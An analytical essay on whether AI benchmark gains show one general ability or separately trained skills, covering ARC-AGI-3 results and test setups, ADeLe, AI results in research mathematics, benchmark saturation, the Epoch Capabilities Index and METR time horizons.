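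An experiment could help distinguish one general ability from many skills trained together. Researchers could start with a model that scores 50 in coding, law and accounting, and train it only in coding until it reaches 70. If the other two scores also rise, the skills depend at least partly on a general ability. If they stay at 50, the skills in those areas have to be trained separately. Commercial models seldom allow such a clean comparison because developers change many things at once and keep most of the details secret.

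Training on Go made AlphaGo better than any person at Go but taught it nothing else. Early language models fit the idea of one general ability better, because training on ordinary web text alone let them beat specialised programs at many language tasks. Today's models have had both broad training on text and a great deal of training on particular kinds of task, so neither example fits them exactly.

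### Evidence that developers build breadth piece by piece

One clue is Burnham's second component, which gives positive weights to tests in which a model works as an agent, for example by using a computer, and negative weights to tests of video understanding and very hard mathematics. A colleague who saw the list told him, "it's Claude". The five highest-scoring models on this component were all Claude models from 2024 and 2025, and the five lowest-scoring were all from OpenAI.

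Anthropic had concentrated on coding and work with software tools. If that had mainly raised a general ability, its models should have become exceptional at advanced mathematics too, but they had not. Burnham takes this as only slight evidence for the contingent world, because the component was barely distinguishable from chance and accounts for much less of the variance than the first one. The result also fits a mostly deep world in which companies add some specialised training on top of a general ability.

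Other data also suggest uneven strengths. Sha and Zhao calculated the effective number of dimensions in the six scores on the Open LLM Leaderboard. Their measure is 1 if a single dimension accounts for all the variation and 6 if six dimensions account for it equally. For the whole leaderboard it was only 1.7. When they sorted the models by average score, it fell from 2.65 among the weakest to 1.40 among fairly strong models, then rose to 2.52 among the strongest. They suggest that the best models differ more because their developers had different priorities, such as reasoning, knowledge or following instructions. That fits the contingent world, though the leaderboard included many copies of related models and Sha and Zhao did not test the explanation directly.

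Training methods sometimes push skills in opposite directions. In Burnell and colleagues' data, models given extra training in following instructions tended to be better at reasoning but worse at plain language modelling. Hardy and colleagues found that one form of instruction training was associated with much higher scores on the ability specific to an instruction-following test, and lower scores on the ability specific to MuSR. Only the first relationship was very stable across their repeated samples. Neither study was an experiment, so other differences between the models could be responsible. Still, a developer could not trade one skill for another if all skills came from one general ability.

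Burnham thinks developers' spending may be stronger evidence. Developers invest heavily in specialised training data, including reinforcement learning environments for particular industries. Each environment is a simulated workplace where a model attempts tasks and a program grades the results. A developer might buy one for accounting and another for insurance claims. If general training made models good at both jobs, much of that spending would seem unnecessary.

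But spending shows what developers believe will be profitable, and they could have reasons to buy specialised data even if one general ability underlies performance across tasks. Accounting tasks might be the cheapest way to raise that ability, or a company might want its model to be good at accounting this year without waiting for a more general improvement. Burnham accepts that training in the environments developers buy may carry over extremely well to other tasks. To find out, we would need to know how a model's insurance scores changed after it trained only on accounting.

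His proposed test is to find a benchmark that measures something unusual and has not leaked into the training data, and see whether scores on it correlate with the first component. They should in the deep world, but in the contingent world they should only if the skill resembles something developers have trained. One difficulty is that outsiders don't know what is in the training data, so they can't be sure what is unusual for a model. Another is that benchmarks on which the best models do badly attract more attention than others, so the well-known examples will make models look more uneven than they are.

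Haznitrama and colleagues came fairly close to this test when they adapted three psychological tests designed for people. The tasks are to complete a grid of patterns, to search boxes for hidden tokens without wasting moves, and to sort cards by a rule that changes without warning. Across ten models, the average score on these tests correlated at 0.86 with the average score on standard benchmarks, as we would expect if models had one general ability. But the correlation was only 0.09 for the version of the pattern test that used images.

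Ten models are too few to conclude much from the second figure, which is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. The tests are also well known, so a model's training data may have described them even if it didn't include these particular questions. Still, the contrast suggests that a high average correlation can hide a skill that developers neglected. Most of the ten models did worse with images than with text across all three tests, while people found the picture version of the pattern test easier.

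### The case for the third view

The third view is strongest when it accepts that models have become broad. Developers have enough money to work on many skills at once, and the same kind of neural network can learn them all. Developers also have a strong commercial reason to do this, since most customers would prefer one model that writes, codes and reads spreadsheets to three separate products. Together, these facts could explain the high correlations and the steady rise across benchmarks without assuming a large general ability. They would also explain why companies with different priorities produce models with different strengths, and why a model can be excellent at one job and poor at another that seems easier.

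Researchers can analyse only the benchmarks that exist, and developers know which of those their customers watch. A skill that nobody trains is also likely to be one that nobody tests, so it is missing from the scores. Even a perfect correlation among published benchmarks would therefore be little evidence about untrained skills, which are the ones that could show whether models have one general ability or many skills trained together.

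The main objection is that a completely contingent world, in which every skill is separate, is hard to believe. Reading, following instructions and keeping track of a long argument are useful in almost every kind of work, so training for one job must help with some others. Models can also answer sensibly about combinations of subjects that no developer could have planned for. These facts count against the extreme version, but they are consistent with a world in which improvements spread only to similar tasks.

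The evidence fits a mixture of one general ability and many skills trained together better than it fits either explanation alone. The general factor is too strong and appears in too many samples to be a statistical accident, but its strength doesn't show that a single ability causes it. The differences between developers are real but modest, and most of the evidence for them comes from small samples or older models. Factor analysis alone will not show how much each explanation contributes.

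### Skills nobody pays to train

If no company trained models to do a court clerk's work, models in the deep world would still get better at it as their general ability rose, though perhaps later than at work they were specifically trained to do. In the contingent world, they would improve only where the job overlaps with trained skills, such as reading documents and filling in forms. They might remain poor at knowing which judge insists on paper copies or when a missing signature matters.

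Burnham concludes that "every percentage point of improvement on every benchmark must be paid for." He doubts that there is a limit in principle to how many skills developers can add this way, but there would be practical limits. Developers would add skills later for work that has few customers or results that are hard to grade, and they could not deliberately train a skill that nobody had noticed was missing.

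Even slight carry-over could matter if developers train enough skills. If they raised each of 50 skills by 10 points, and 1% of each gain carried over to every other skill, an untrained skill would gain 0.1 points from each of the 50, or 5 points in total. With only ten trained skills, it would gain 1 point. These numbers are invented, and the small gains may not add up if training on all 50 skills teaches the model the same thing. But training many skills could noticeably improve neglected ones even if researchers who study one skill at a time find little carry-over.

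The two worlds also differ in how a fall in investment would affect progress. In the contingent world, Burnham expects broad improvement to continue only as long as growth and investment let developers pay for it. If investment fell, developers would presumably keep training models for coding and other profitable work and drop the skills with the fewest buyers. Models would keep improving for a while, but at a narrower range of tasks. In the deep world, a cut would slow progress on profitable and unprofitable skills alike.

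## Whether skill carries over to unfamiliar problems

One general ability and many separately trained skills can produce the same benchmark scores, but they should produce different results on kinds of problems the model wasn't trained on. Optimists expect each generation of models to do better on its first attempt at such problems. Sceptics expect poor first results regardless of earlier scores, because if developers train skills one by one, a model should do well only on problems that resemble its training.

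Problems can be unfamiliar to different degrees. A new puzzle in a known format is only slightly unfamiliar, and a game with unknown rules is more unfamiliar. An open problem in mathematics has no known answer, but it belongs to a subject on which models have trained extensively.

### Puzzles built to be new

The longest-running attempt to test whether skill carries over to unfamiliar problems is the ARC-AGI series, which the AI researcher François Chollet began in 2019. Each puzzle in the first version shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorised answers don't help. The rules rely only on ideas that nearly everyone has, such as symmetry and the persistence of objects.

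Language models solved almost none of these puzzles for years. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. After training on the public puzzles, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 then scored 75.7%.

ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with the same format but more complicated rules. Greg Kamradt, president of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, says in Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel* that the average person scored 66% and that five to ten people together would get every puzzle right. o3 scored 3%, according to Chollet and colleagues' paper *ARC-AGI-2* (May 2025). In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes.

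ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small video games (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls or the goal. The opening level is easy, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

The foundation had ten members of the public try each game, and kept only games that at least two of them finished. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two testers finished each game, not that an average person would score 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimated from the foundation's logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

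The score rewards players who learn quickly. For each completed level it is

*S* = min(1.15, *h*/*a*)²

where *h* is the number of actions a typical successful person took and *a* is the number the model took. A model that needs twice as many actions as the person gets 25% for the level. Later levels also count for more: in a game of five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15. This makes low scores look worse than they are. A model could finish the opening level of every such game and still score 0.5% overall, if it took about 3.7 times as many actions as the person.

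The best score at launch was in fact 0.5%. The later figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*:

| Model | Date | Standard setup | Setup adapted to the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | By December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
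| Claude Fable 5.2 | By December 2026 | 81.2% | – |

### Adaptability or practice

The March scores fitted the predictions of both sceptics and the skill-by-skill view. Models that had improved rapidly on ARC-AGI-2 scored close to zero on a new format from the same designers. Eight months later, one of them had a perfect score. Either models had become much better at solving unfamiliar problems, or developers, who could study 25 public games, had prepared them for similar ones.

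There is good evidence for real adaptability. The foundation keeps 110 games private and deliberately made them unlike the public ones, so a stored solution would be little help. It checked novelty by asking whether one program could solve two games and still be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If so, the games were probably too similar.

Astra's notes also look like those of a player who is learning. In one game, it invented a shorthand for the positions of the moving parts and the order in which to lengthen or shorten them. In a separate trial, ARC Prize let it write and run code. For a maze game with guards, it wrote a route finder, added programs for combat and moving patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened. With the adapted setup, it used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels, which a player trying moves at random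 could not have done. Even Marcus, a long-standing sceptic, called the system impressive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), though he said the key question was how robust this ability is.

The argument that practice raised scores starts with the older tests. The foundation believes that developers' models had been trained on huge numbers of ARC-like puzzles, whether or not anybody intended it. A developer can have a model invent puzzles, solve them and check the answers, then train it on the reasoning that worked, and repeat this millions of times. This differs from ordinary contamination because no test question has to leak. When the foundation tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt didn't name the test or explain which number stood for which colour, but the model's reasoning still correctly used 3 for green and 6 for magenta. This is convincing evidence that the model knew the format,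 but it doesn't show how much that knowledge raised its score.

Faisal reports that a model with 76 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. That is more than ten times o3's score in May 2025. The model is tiny by current standards and presumably can do little else, so a score of 35% on ARC-AGI-2 can't require broad competence.

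Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a contest entry that reached 75.56% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3 with a freely available model, limited hardware and no internet access. He did not train it on the test games. His agents test guesses about the rules with short bursts of moves, and keep files of the rules they have confirmed and ruled out. These methods would be useful for exploring almost anything, but a person chose them with the test in mind. Frieder attributes the result to many such choices rather than to any one component.

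Neither Frieder's entry nor the tiny model shows how OpenAI trained Astra. ARC Prize reports no slip like Gemini's in its analysis, and outsiders cannot inspect the training data. The two readings may also be partly compatible. A model that has played thousands of invented games may have learned how to explore a game. That is a real skill and will help with the next game, but it might help much less with an unfamiliar accounting system.

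The results rule out the strongest sceptical view, that models can only reproduce solutions they have seen. They don't establish that models adapt equally well outside puzzles and games. In one example from outside the test, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a commercial game released after the model's training data ended. But the game is a sequel, and advice about the original is easy to find.

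First scores on a new format are more informative than later ones because developers have had no chance to prepare. According to Faisal, the foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require players to invent new ideas. A score of 40% by the best models in the first week would be better evidence for the optimist wager than a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3.

### What the gap between setups shows

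GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores on the same games are almost 30 points apart. OpenAI had found the main reason in July, when it investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly. The official setup discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. The model could see its recent moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time.

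OpenAI kept the model's reasoning and summarized older material instead of deleting it. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much. This also casts doubt on some earlier diagnoses. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that the foundation studied 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and attributed their scores of under 1% to errors in reasoning, but forgetting may have caused some of those errors.

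In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts general settings that any customer can use but objects to setups built for the benchmark. ARC Prize now publishes both scores.

Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, puts the matter too strongly in that title (a harness is a test setup). The adapted setup preserves what Astra has worked out and adds no hints about the games. Setups with hints behave differently. The foundation hired researchers to build some after seeing only three public games, then tried them on the rest. With one of these, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0.0% to 97.1% on a version of one game and stayed at 0.0% on another. GPT-6 Astra's gain was much more even, at least across reasoning settings:

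| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Extra reasoning effort barely improved Astra's score when its memory was kept. Without that memory, more effort helped a great deal, except that Astra scored higher with no private reasoning than with a little. One possible explanation is that a model that can't reason privately does its reasoning in the visible reply, which the standard setup keeps. If so, the standard score depends heavily on how well a model's replies record what it will need later, when those replies are all it remembers.

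The adapted score is the better guide to whether GPT-6.2 Astra can work out an unfamiliar game, and it is closer to what customers would get. But the standard score is also evidence about carry-over, because OpenAI trains its models with their reasoning kept, so they are not used to losing it. A person in that position would soon learn to write fuller notes. Astra adapted only partly, while Fable 5.2 did better under the same conditions. ARC Prize argues that a future AGI should be able to cope with those conditions.

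Even a perfect score would leave a lot untested because, as ARC Prize points out, the games are tightly bounded, with fixed rules and definite goals. Astra's 99.9% run also cost about $19,000, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while the foundation paid people about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

### Predicting success from a task's demands

A buyer may care more about knowing in advance which new tasks a model will fail than about whether it adapts. ADeLe ("AI evaluation with Demand Levels") is a method for predicting such failures. The ADeLe Team published it in *Nature* in April 2026, after a first version in early 2025.

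The researchers began by choosing 18 dimensions on which tasks make demands, such as attention, comprehension, several kinds of reasoning and knowledge of particular sciences. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) notes that another dimension is how unusual the task is. For each dimension, experts helped to write a scale that describes what low and high demands look like. The rest of the method works as follows:

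1. Rate every question in a set of benchmarks on all 18 scales.
2. Give the questions to a model and, for each dimension, plot its success rate against the level of demand. The 18 curves form its ability profile.
3. Rate a new task on the same scales, and compare its demands with the profile to estimate the chance of success.

Suppose a model solves 90% of tasks at level 2 for logical reasoning, half at level 4 and almost none at level 6, but its success rate drops at much lower levels for legal knowledge. Its estimated chance of success on a contract task that requires little reasoning but a lot of legal knowledge would then be low, even if its average benchmark score were excellent.

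The team tested the method on 15 models. They measured its accuracy by AUROC, the probability that it gave a task the model solved a higher chance of success than a task the model failed. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Scores ranged from 0.775 to 0.882 across the models for new questions from familiar types of task, and from 0.732 to 0.851 for types of task the method had not used before. The average fell only from about 0.82 to 0.80, and no model's score fell by more than 0.05.

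That is a small loss, and it supports the idea that test results can predict performance beyond the test. It also explains some contradictory claims about whether AI can reason. Models succeeded on easy reasoning tasks and failed on hard ones, and researchers who tested one kind or the other described their results as a finding about reasoning in general.

But the models may have trained on plenty of similar material, even though the tasks were new to the method. The method could also score well if skills hardly carried over at all, because correctly predicted failures count toward its score. ADeLe is therefore evidence that success is predictable, not that models adapt. A high AUROC means only that the method ranks tasks well by how likely the model is to succeed, so it could reach 0.85 for a model that fails 95% of a firm's tasks.

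The ADeLe team argues that a single ability score predicts much less well than a profile of 18 dimensions. Zhu found less benefit from profiles, since a plain average of other tests predicted scores on work benchmarks almost as well as three factors did. The results may differ because ADeLe also rates the demands of each question, so it can predict whether a model will pass a particular one. The most recent OpenAI model in the ADeLe study was o1, and the team acknowledges that much stronger models have appeared since.

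### Research mathematics

Open problems are the hardest test of written problem-solving, because no model can have memorised the answer and good mathematicians have usually tried and failed to find it. In September 2026, as an earlier section described, an OpenAI model helped settle the Navier–Stokes problem. In November, Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture that bears on how prime numbers are spread out.

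Between the two, on 6 October, OpenAI made a much larger release of 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of them the next day over a sign error, according to *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (Retraction Watch, October 2026). The model had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, Mowshowitz reported that month in *New Math from OpenAI*.

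Mathematicians had left these problems open, so a success rate of about 9% is better than it might sound. Knowing the rate is also valuable because of selection bias in reported AI discoveries, which the mathematician Terence Tao discussed in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel. People hear about the successes and seldom about the failed attempts, but here they know roughly how many attempts there were. However, the 9% figure includes partial progress and depends on the choice of the 4,000 problems.

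These answers were new, but a model can produce new answers with old methods if it knows every technique in the literature and tries combinations that no specialist had thought of. Some of the autumn's results seem to go further. On the same day as the large release, OpenAI published a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the best solution to certain problems. Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that Dana Moshkovitz said the proof introduces a completely new construction. She had worked on the conjecture for years, so she was well placed to recognise a reworked version of a familiar idea.

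To estimate how common this is, specialists could take a random sample of the 372 problems and judge whether the key step in each was already in the literature. They could do the same for the problems the model failed to solve, once somebody solves them. If nearly all the successes relied on known techniques and the failed problems required new ones, that would favour the view that models extend trained skills only slightly beyond familiar problems. Moshkovitz's verdict suggests that at least some problems would not fit that pattern.

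In *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?*, Frank (2026) points out that people gave the models both the problems and the history of work on them. He also argues that mathematics was always going to suit machines because, like chess, it follows formal rules. That explains why a computer can check a proof but not why it can find one, since mathematicians had the same rules for decades without solving these problems.

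His better argument is that other sciences depend on experiments in the physical world. Within mathematics, skill has clearly carried over from practice problems to cutting-edge research. But developers have trained models very heavily in mathematics, so this is carry-over within a subject. That fits the skill-by-skill view, provided that a single trained skill can extend much further than many of the view's supporters expected.

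### Understanding and feedback

Tao spoke about the purpose of such work at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July 2026, before the autumn's results. *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (Simons Foundation, 2026) reports that he wanted mathematicians to discuss their field's goals and values, not only how good AI will become. His point is that mathematicians pose problems for the understanding they gain by working on them. A famous conjecture is often useful because people develop new theories while trying and failing to prove it. If a machine solves it first, they may never develop those theories.

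Leading mathematicians make the same argument in an open letter that Frank quotes. They call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding, and warn that mass-produced true-or-false answers could destroy fertile ground. This resembles the complaint about construct validity, because a solved problem was good evidence of understanding when only people solved problems but may be worse evidence now.

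One reply is that people can learn from a proof whoever wrote it. Moshkovitz found a new construction in the Unique Games proof that other researchers can now study and try elsewhere. Tao's point is also more about the purpose of mathematics than about what models can do. An engineer who needs to know whether an equation behaves well doesn't need the prover to have learned anything. Still, the point matters for broad competence, because the count of 372 leaves out much of a mathematician's job, including deciding which questions deserve attention, explaining why a result is true, and noticing that two subjects are connected.

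In *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (2026), Gautam Mukunda doubts that the trend in mathematics will continue in other fields. He notes that in about three years OpenAI's models went from school mathematics to Navier–Stokes, which took 88 hours, but he thinks it would be a mistake to expect the same trend in medicine. Mathematics, coding and weather forecasting all offer plenty of data, quick feedback and clear right answers. A cancer treatment has to be tried on living bodies, which can take years to respond.

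Mukunda offers two historical examples. Los Alamos, where the physicists designed the atomic bomb, accounted for only 4% of the Manhattan Project's cost, while the plants that made uranium and plutonium accounted for 80%. In 1903 the well-funded Samuel Langley's aeroplane fell into the Potomac, while the Wright brothers, who had tested as many as 200 wing shapes in a wind tunnel, flew. Mukunda also expects diminishing returns from intelligence, because people apply it first where feedback is best, leaving the problems where it helps least.

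By contrast, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thinks that with powerful AI, biology might advance as far in five to ten years as it otherwise would in 50 to 100. Yet Mukunda observes that Amodei also asked which other inputs would become the constraint once intelligence was plentiful. The two men disagree about how much those inputs would limit progress.

The reply to Mukunda is that slow results don't imply low ability. Even a brilliant biologist has to wait for a trial to finish. If AI designed better trials than people do but cures still took ten years, Mukunda would be right about cures, but AI could still be as competent as the optimist claims.

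His argument is a bigger problem for the wager if slow feedback also keeps models from becoming good biologists. Then a model trained on proofs and code would be no better at choosing a promising drug, and developers would have no quick way to train it to be. Researchers could test this without waiting for a cure by giving successive models the plans of several hundred trials already under way, recording each model's estimate of which will succeed, and comparing the estimates with the results as they arrive. If the models that are better at mathematics also forecast the results better, without special training in trials, their skill would have carried over to a field where feedback takes years.

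## Whether a fast rise in scores is a fast rise in ability

In eight months, the best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.5% to 100%. The size of that rise depends heavily on the scoring formula, which squares the ratio of a person's number of actions to the model's. If a model cuts its actions on a level from four times the person's number to twice that number, its score for the level rises from 6% to 25%, and halving them again raises it to 100%.

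Most benchmarks score models by the percentage of questions they answer correctly. A model that scores 80% is probably better at that kind of question than one that scores 60%, but equal gains in score don't necessarily reflect equal gains in ability. The gain from 40% to 60% might come from questions that can all be solved with one trick, while the gain from 60% to 80% might come from questions that each need a different idea.

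Suppose a company releases one model a year, with these invented scores on the same test:

| Year | Score | Gain in points | Right answers per wrong answer | Gain in that ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | – | 1 | – |
| 2 | 75% | 25 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 90% | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| 4 | 96.4% | 6.4 | 27 | 18 |

Progress is slowing down when measured in percentage points but speeding up when measured by the ratio of right to wrong answers. That ratio triples every year, so progress is a straight line on a logarithmic chart, where each tripling has the same height. All three descriptions fit the scores. We would need a separate measure of ability to know which one fits ability, and having that measure would make the test largely unnecessary.

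Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that nobody has a good measure for the vertical axis of charts of AI progress. A score measures how well a model answers certain questions, which is only loosely related to the skill people care about. A higher score can still indicate more skill, but the size of the increase usually doesn't show how much more. For example, someone who runs 100 metres in half the time is twice as fast, and speed helps in football, but nobody would call them twice as good at football.

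This is a problem for both "AI is improving exponentially" and "AI is hitting a wall", because both are claims about the size of gains in ability. Lewis thinks people can still roughly rank big gaps. For example, they agree that the gap in democracy between the United States and North Korea is larger than the one between the United States and Iceland. But for most purposes, he would rather argue about specific results in their own units, such as the number of security incidents.

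### Tests that run out of room

Percentages also stop at 100, so progress on a fixed test must eventually slow down, whatever happens to ability. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, looked at how often this has happened in 60 text benchmarks. For each, they took the gap between the best score and the fifth-best, and divided it by the gap's standard error, a measure of how much the gap could vary by chance. If the result is *R*, their saturation index is

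*S* = e^(−*R*²)

The index is 1 when the five models tie, and close to 0 when the gap between them is much too large to be due to chance. It was at least 0.7 on 29 of the 60 benchmarks, a range classed as high or very high saturation.

That count depends a lot on how they estimated chance variation in scores. The usual formula for the standard error uses the number of questions, but they used its square root so that a few enormous tests wouldn't dominate. For a 400-question test on which the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best 85%, their method gives a saturation index of about 0.8, while the usual formula gives about 0.01. They report that switching to the usual formula hardly changes the order of the benchmarks, but only 18% of them stay in the same one of five saturation classes. The study is therefore better evidence about which tests saturate than about how many have. The index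 also treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so a test on which the top five models all score about 30% would count as saturated too.

Tests with more questions were less saturated, and tests that experts assembled took longer to saturate. Keeping the questions private made little difference, although only eight of the benchmarks were private. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were already saturated, compared with 54.5% of those over five years old. This difference was not statistically significant. If so many tests stop distinguishing the leading models that soon, tracking progress over several years requires combining results from different tests.

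### One scale from many tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index does this with Epoch AI's collection of benchmark results, the same data in which Burnham found one dominant dimension. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark is

score = 1/(1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If *α* is 1, a model one unit above the benchmark scores 73% and a model two units above it scores 88%.

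Nobody sets the difficulties by hand. A computer finds the values of *C*, *D* and *α* that best fit all the results together, and this works because some models have taken both easy and hard tests. Here are three invented models, with *α* equal to 1 for both tests:

| Model | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | not taken |
| B | 88% | 27% |
| C | not taken | 73% |

Model A is level with the easy test. Model B is two units above the easy test and one unit below the hard test, so the hard test is three units harder than the easy one. Model C is one unit above the hard test, which puts it four units above model A, even though models A and C have no test in common.

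The scale's zero and the size of its unit remain arbitrary. Adding ten to every capability and difficulty would leave all the predicted scores unchanged. Epoch AI chose to set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so these scores don't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable. Epoch AI does treat the gaps between scores as meaningful, and says that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150.

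Lewis objects that those equal gaps come from the formula, which assumes that, on every benchmark, going from 50% to 73% takes the same improvement as going from 73% to 88%. Other S-shaped curves can fit the scores about as well and would stretch some gaps and shrink others. He considers this a fairly minor problem, since even replacing each model's index value with its rank produces a similar chart.

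He worries more about which tests enter the index. People design new benchmarks to tell current models apart, and since 2024 many of these have tested mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which new models are trained to do. The steepness *α* is on average about 1.5 times as high in these newer tests as in older ones. The formula can correct for that only if every benchmark's curve has the same basic shape, which he doubts. A change in the kinds of tests people make could therefore bend the line even if ability grew steadily.

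### Difficulty measured in working hours

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, uses a unit that means something outside the test, the time a skilled person needs. It finds a model's time horizon in three steps:

1. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no reliable time, it uses an estimate.
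2. The model attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures. The chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵝ), where *h* and *β* are numbers that METR estimates for each model.
3. METR reads off the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. This is *h*, since the formula gives 1/2 when *t* equals *h*.

A model's horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, at which the model succeeds 50% of the time. Models usually finish these tasks several times faster than people do, so the horizon doesn't measure how long a model can work alone. The 50% is an average across tasks, and the success rate on a single task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed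 at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

From 2019 to 2025, the longest horizon doubled about every seven months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. At that rate horizons grow about tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold before. Public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

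A tenfold increase in horizon may not mean a tenfold increase in ability. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 719 minutes. Lewis points out that if ability were proportional to horizon, that one upgrade would have added more ability than the whole earlier history of AI. He suspects that horizons grow exponentially partly because the time people need for a task seems to multiply with each step up in difficulty. A model that improved by equal steps would then have an exponentially growing horizon. In METR's data, the horizon about doubles each time models can do another 6% of the tasks.

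When Epoch AI launched its index, a gain of five points roughly matched one doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, a steady rise in the index is an exponential rise in the horizon, and the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 would correspond to about a 16-fold increase. An employer who pays by the hour may have good reason to prefer the time horizon as a measure of a model's usefulness, but that does not make it a closer measure of ability.

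### What the critics dispute

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the benchmark is too flawed to support any meaningful conclusion. His first complaint is that the tasks are too tidy. Software scores them all, none involves working with other people or AI agents, and very few penalize a single mistake. In its original paper, METR rated the longer tasks for messiness, and no model it tested succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half.

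METR accepts much of this. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* calls the tasks much "cleaner" than real paid work and warns that an eight-hour horizon would not let AI automate every job. METR also found similar exponential growth in other fields, though the lengths of the horizons differed greatly. One of the original paper's main authors, listing the method's limitations for METR (2026), put horizons for visual computer use at 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. This position defends the trend but abandons the horizon as a general measure of what AI can do.

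Witkin also distrusts the human times. He estimates that about three people completed each of the main tasks. METR found most of them through its staff's professional contacts and paid them by the hour, which gave many of them a reason to work slowly despite bonuses for speed. On some jobs from METR's own code, its engineers were 5 to 18 times faster than the people it had hired. METR replies that its times represent someone new to a project, such as a freelancer.

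If all the recorded times were five times too long, every horizon would be five times too long and the doubling time would stay the same. Witkin replies that the errors may not be uniform, since experts might save the most time on long tasks. He is right that this would slow the trend, but by less than the size of the errors suggests. Suppose the true time in minutes is the recorded time raised to the power 0.8. One minute would stay one minute, and 27 hours would become about six. The doubling time would rise only from 3.6 months to 4.5 (3.6 ÷ 0.8), even though the longest recorded times were more than four times too long.

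*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) supports the same conclusion. This reanalysis allowed for failed human attempts, tasks that only one or two people had finished, and tasks with estimated times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were much less certain, because a consistent error in the human times could plausibly change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. It remains untested whether METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people, a bias that could also change the doubling time.

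Long tasks have been the weakest part of the data. In March 2026, when METR (2026) examined how its modelling choices affected the results, it had about 230 tasks, none over 30 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR left out the public tasks, the estimate fell from just under 12 hours to about seven, almost entirely because this removed a handful of research tasks on which the model had done very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks.

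*How to game the METR plot* reports that only 14 tasks fell in the range of task lengths that mattered most for the models of the time. Many were in cybersecurity and machine learning, which, according to the paper, developers train models on directly. With so few tasks, one or two extra successes could lengthen a model's time horizon considerably.

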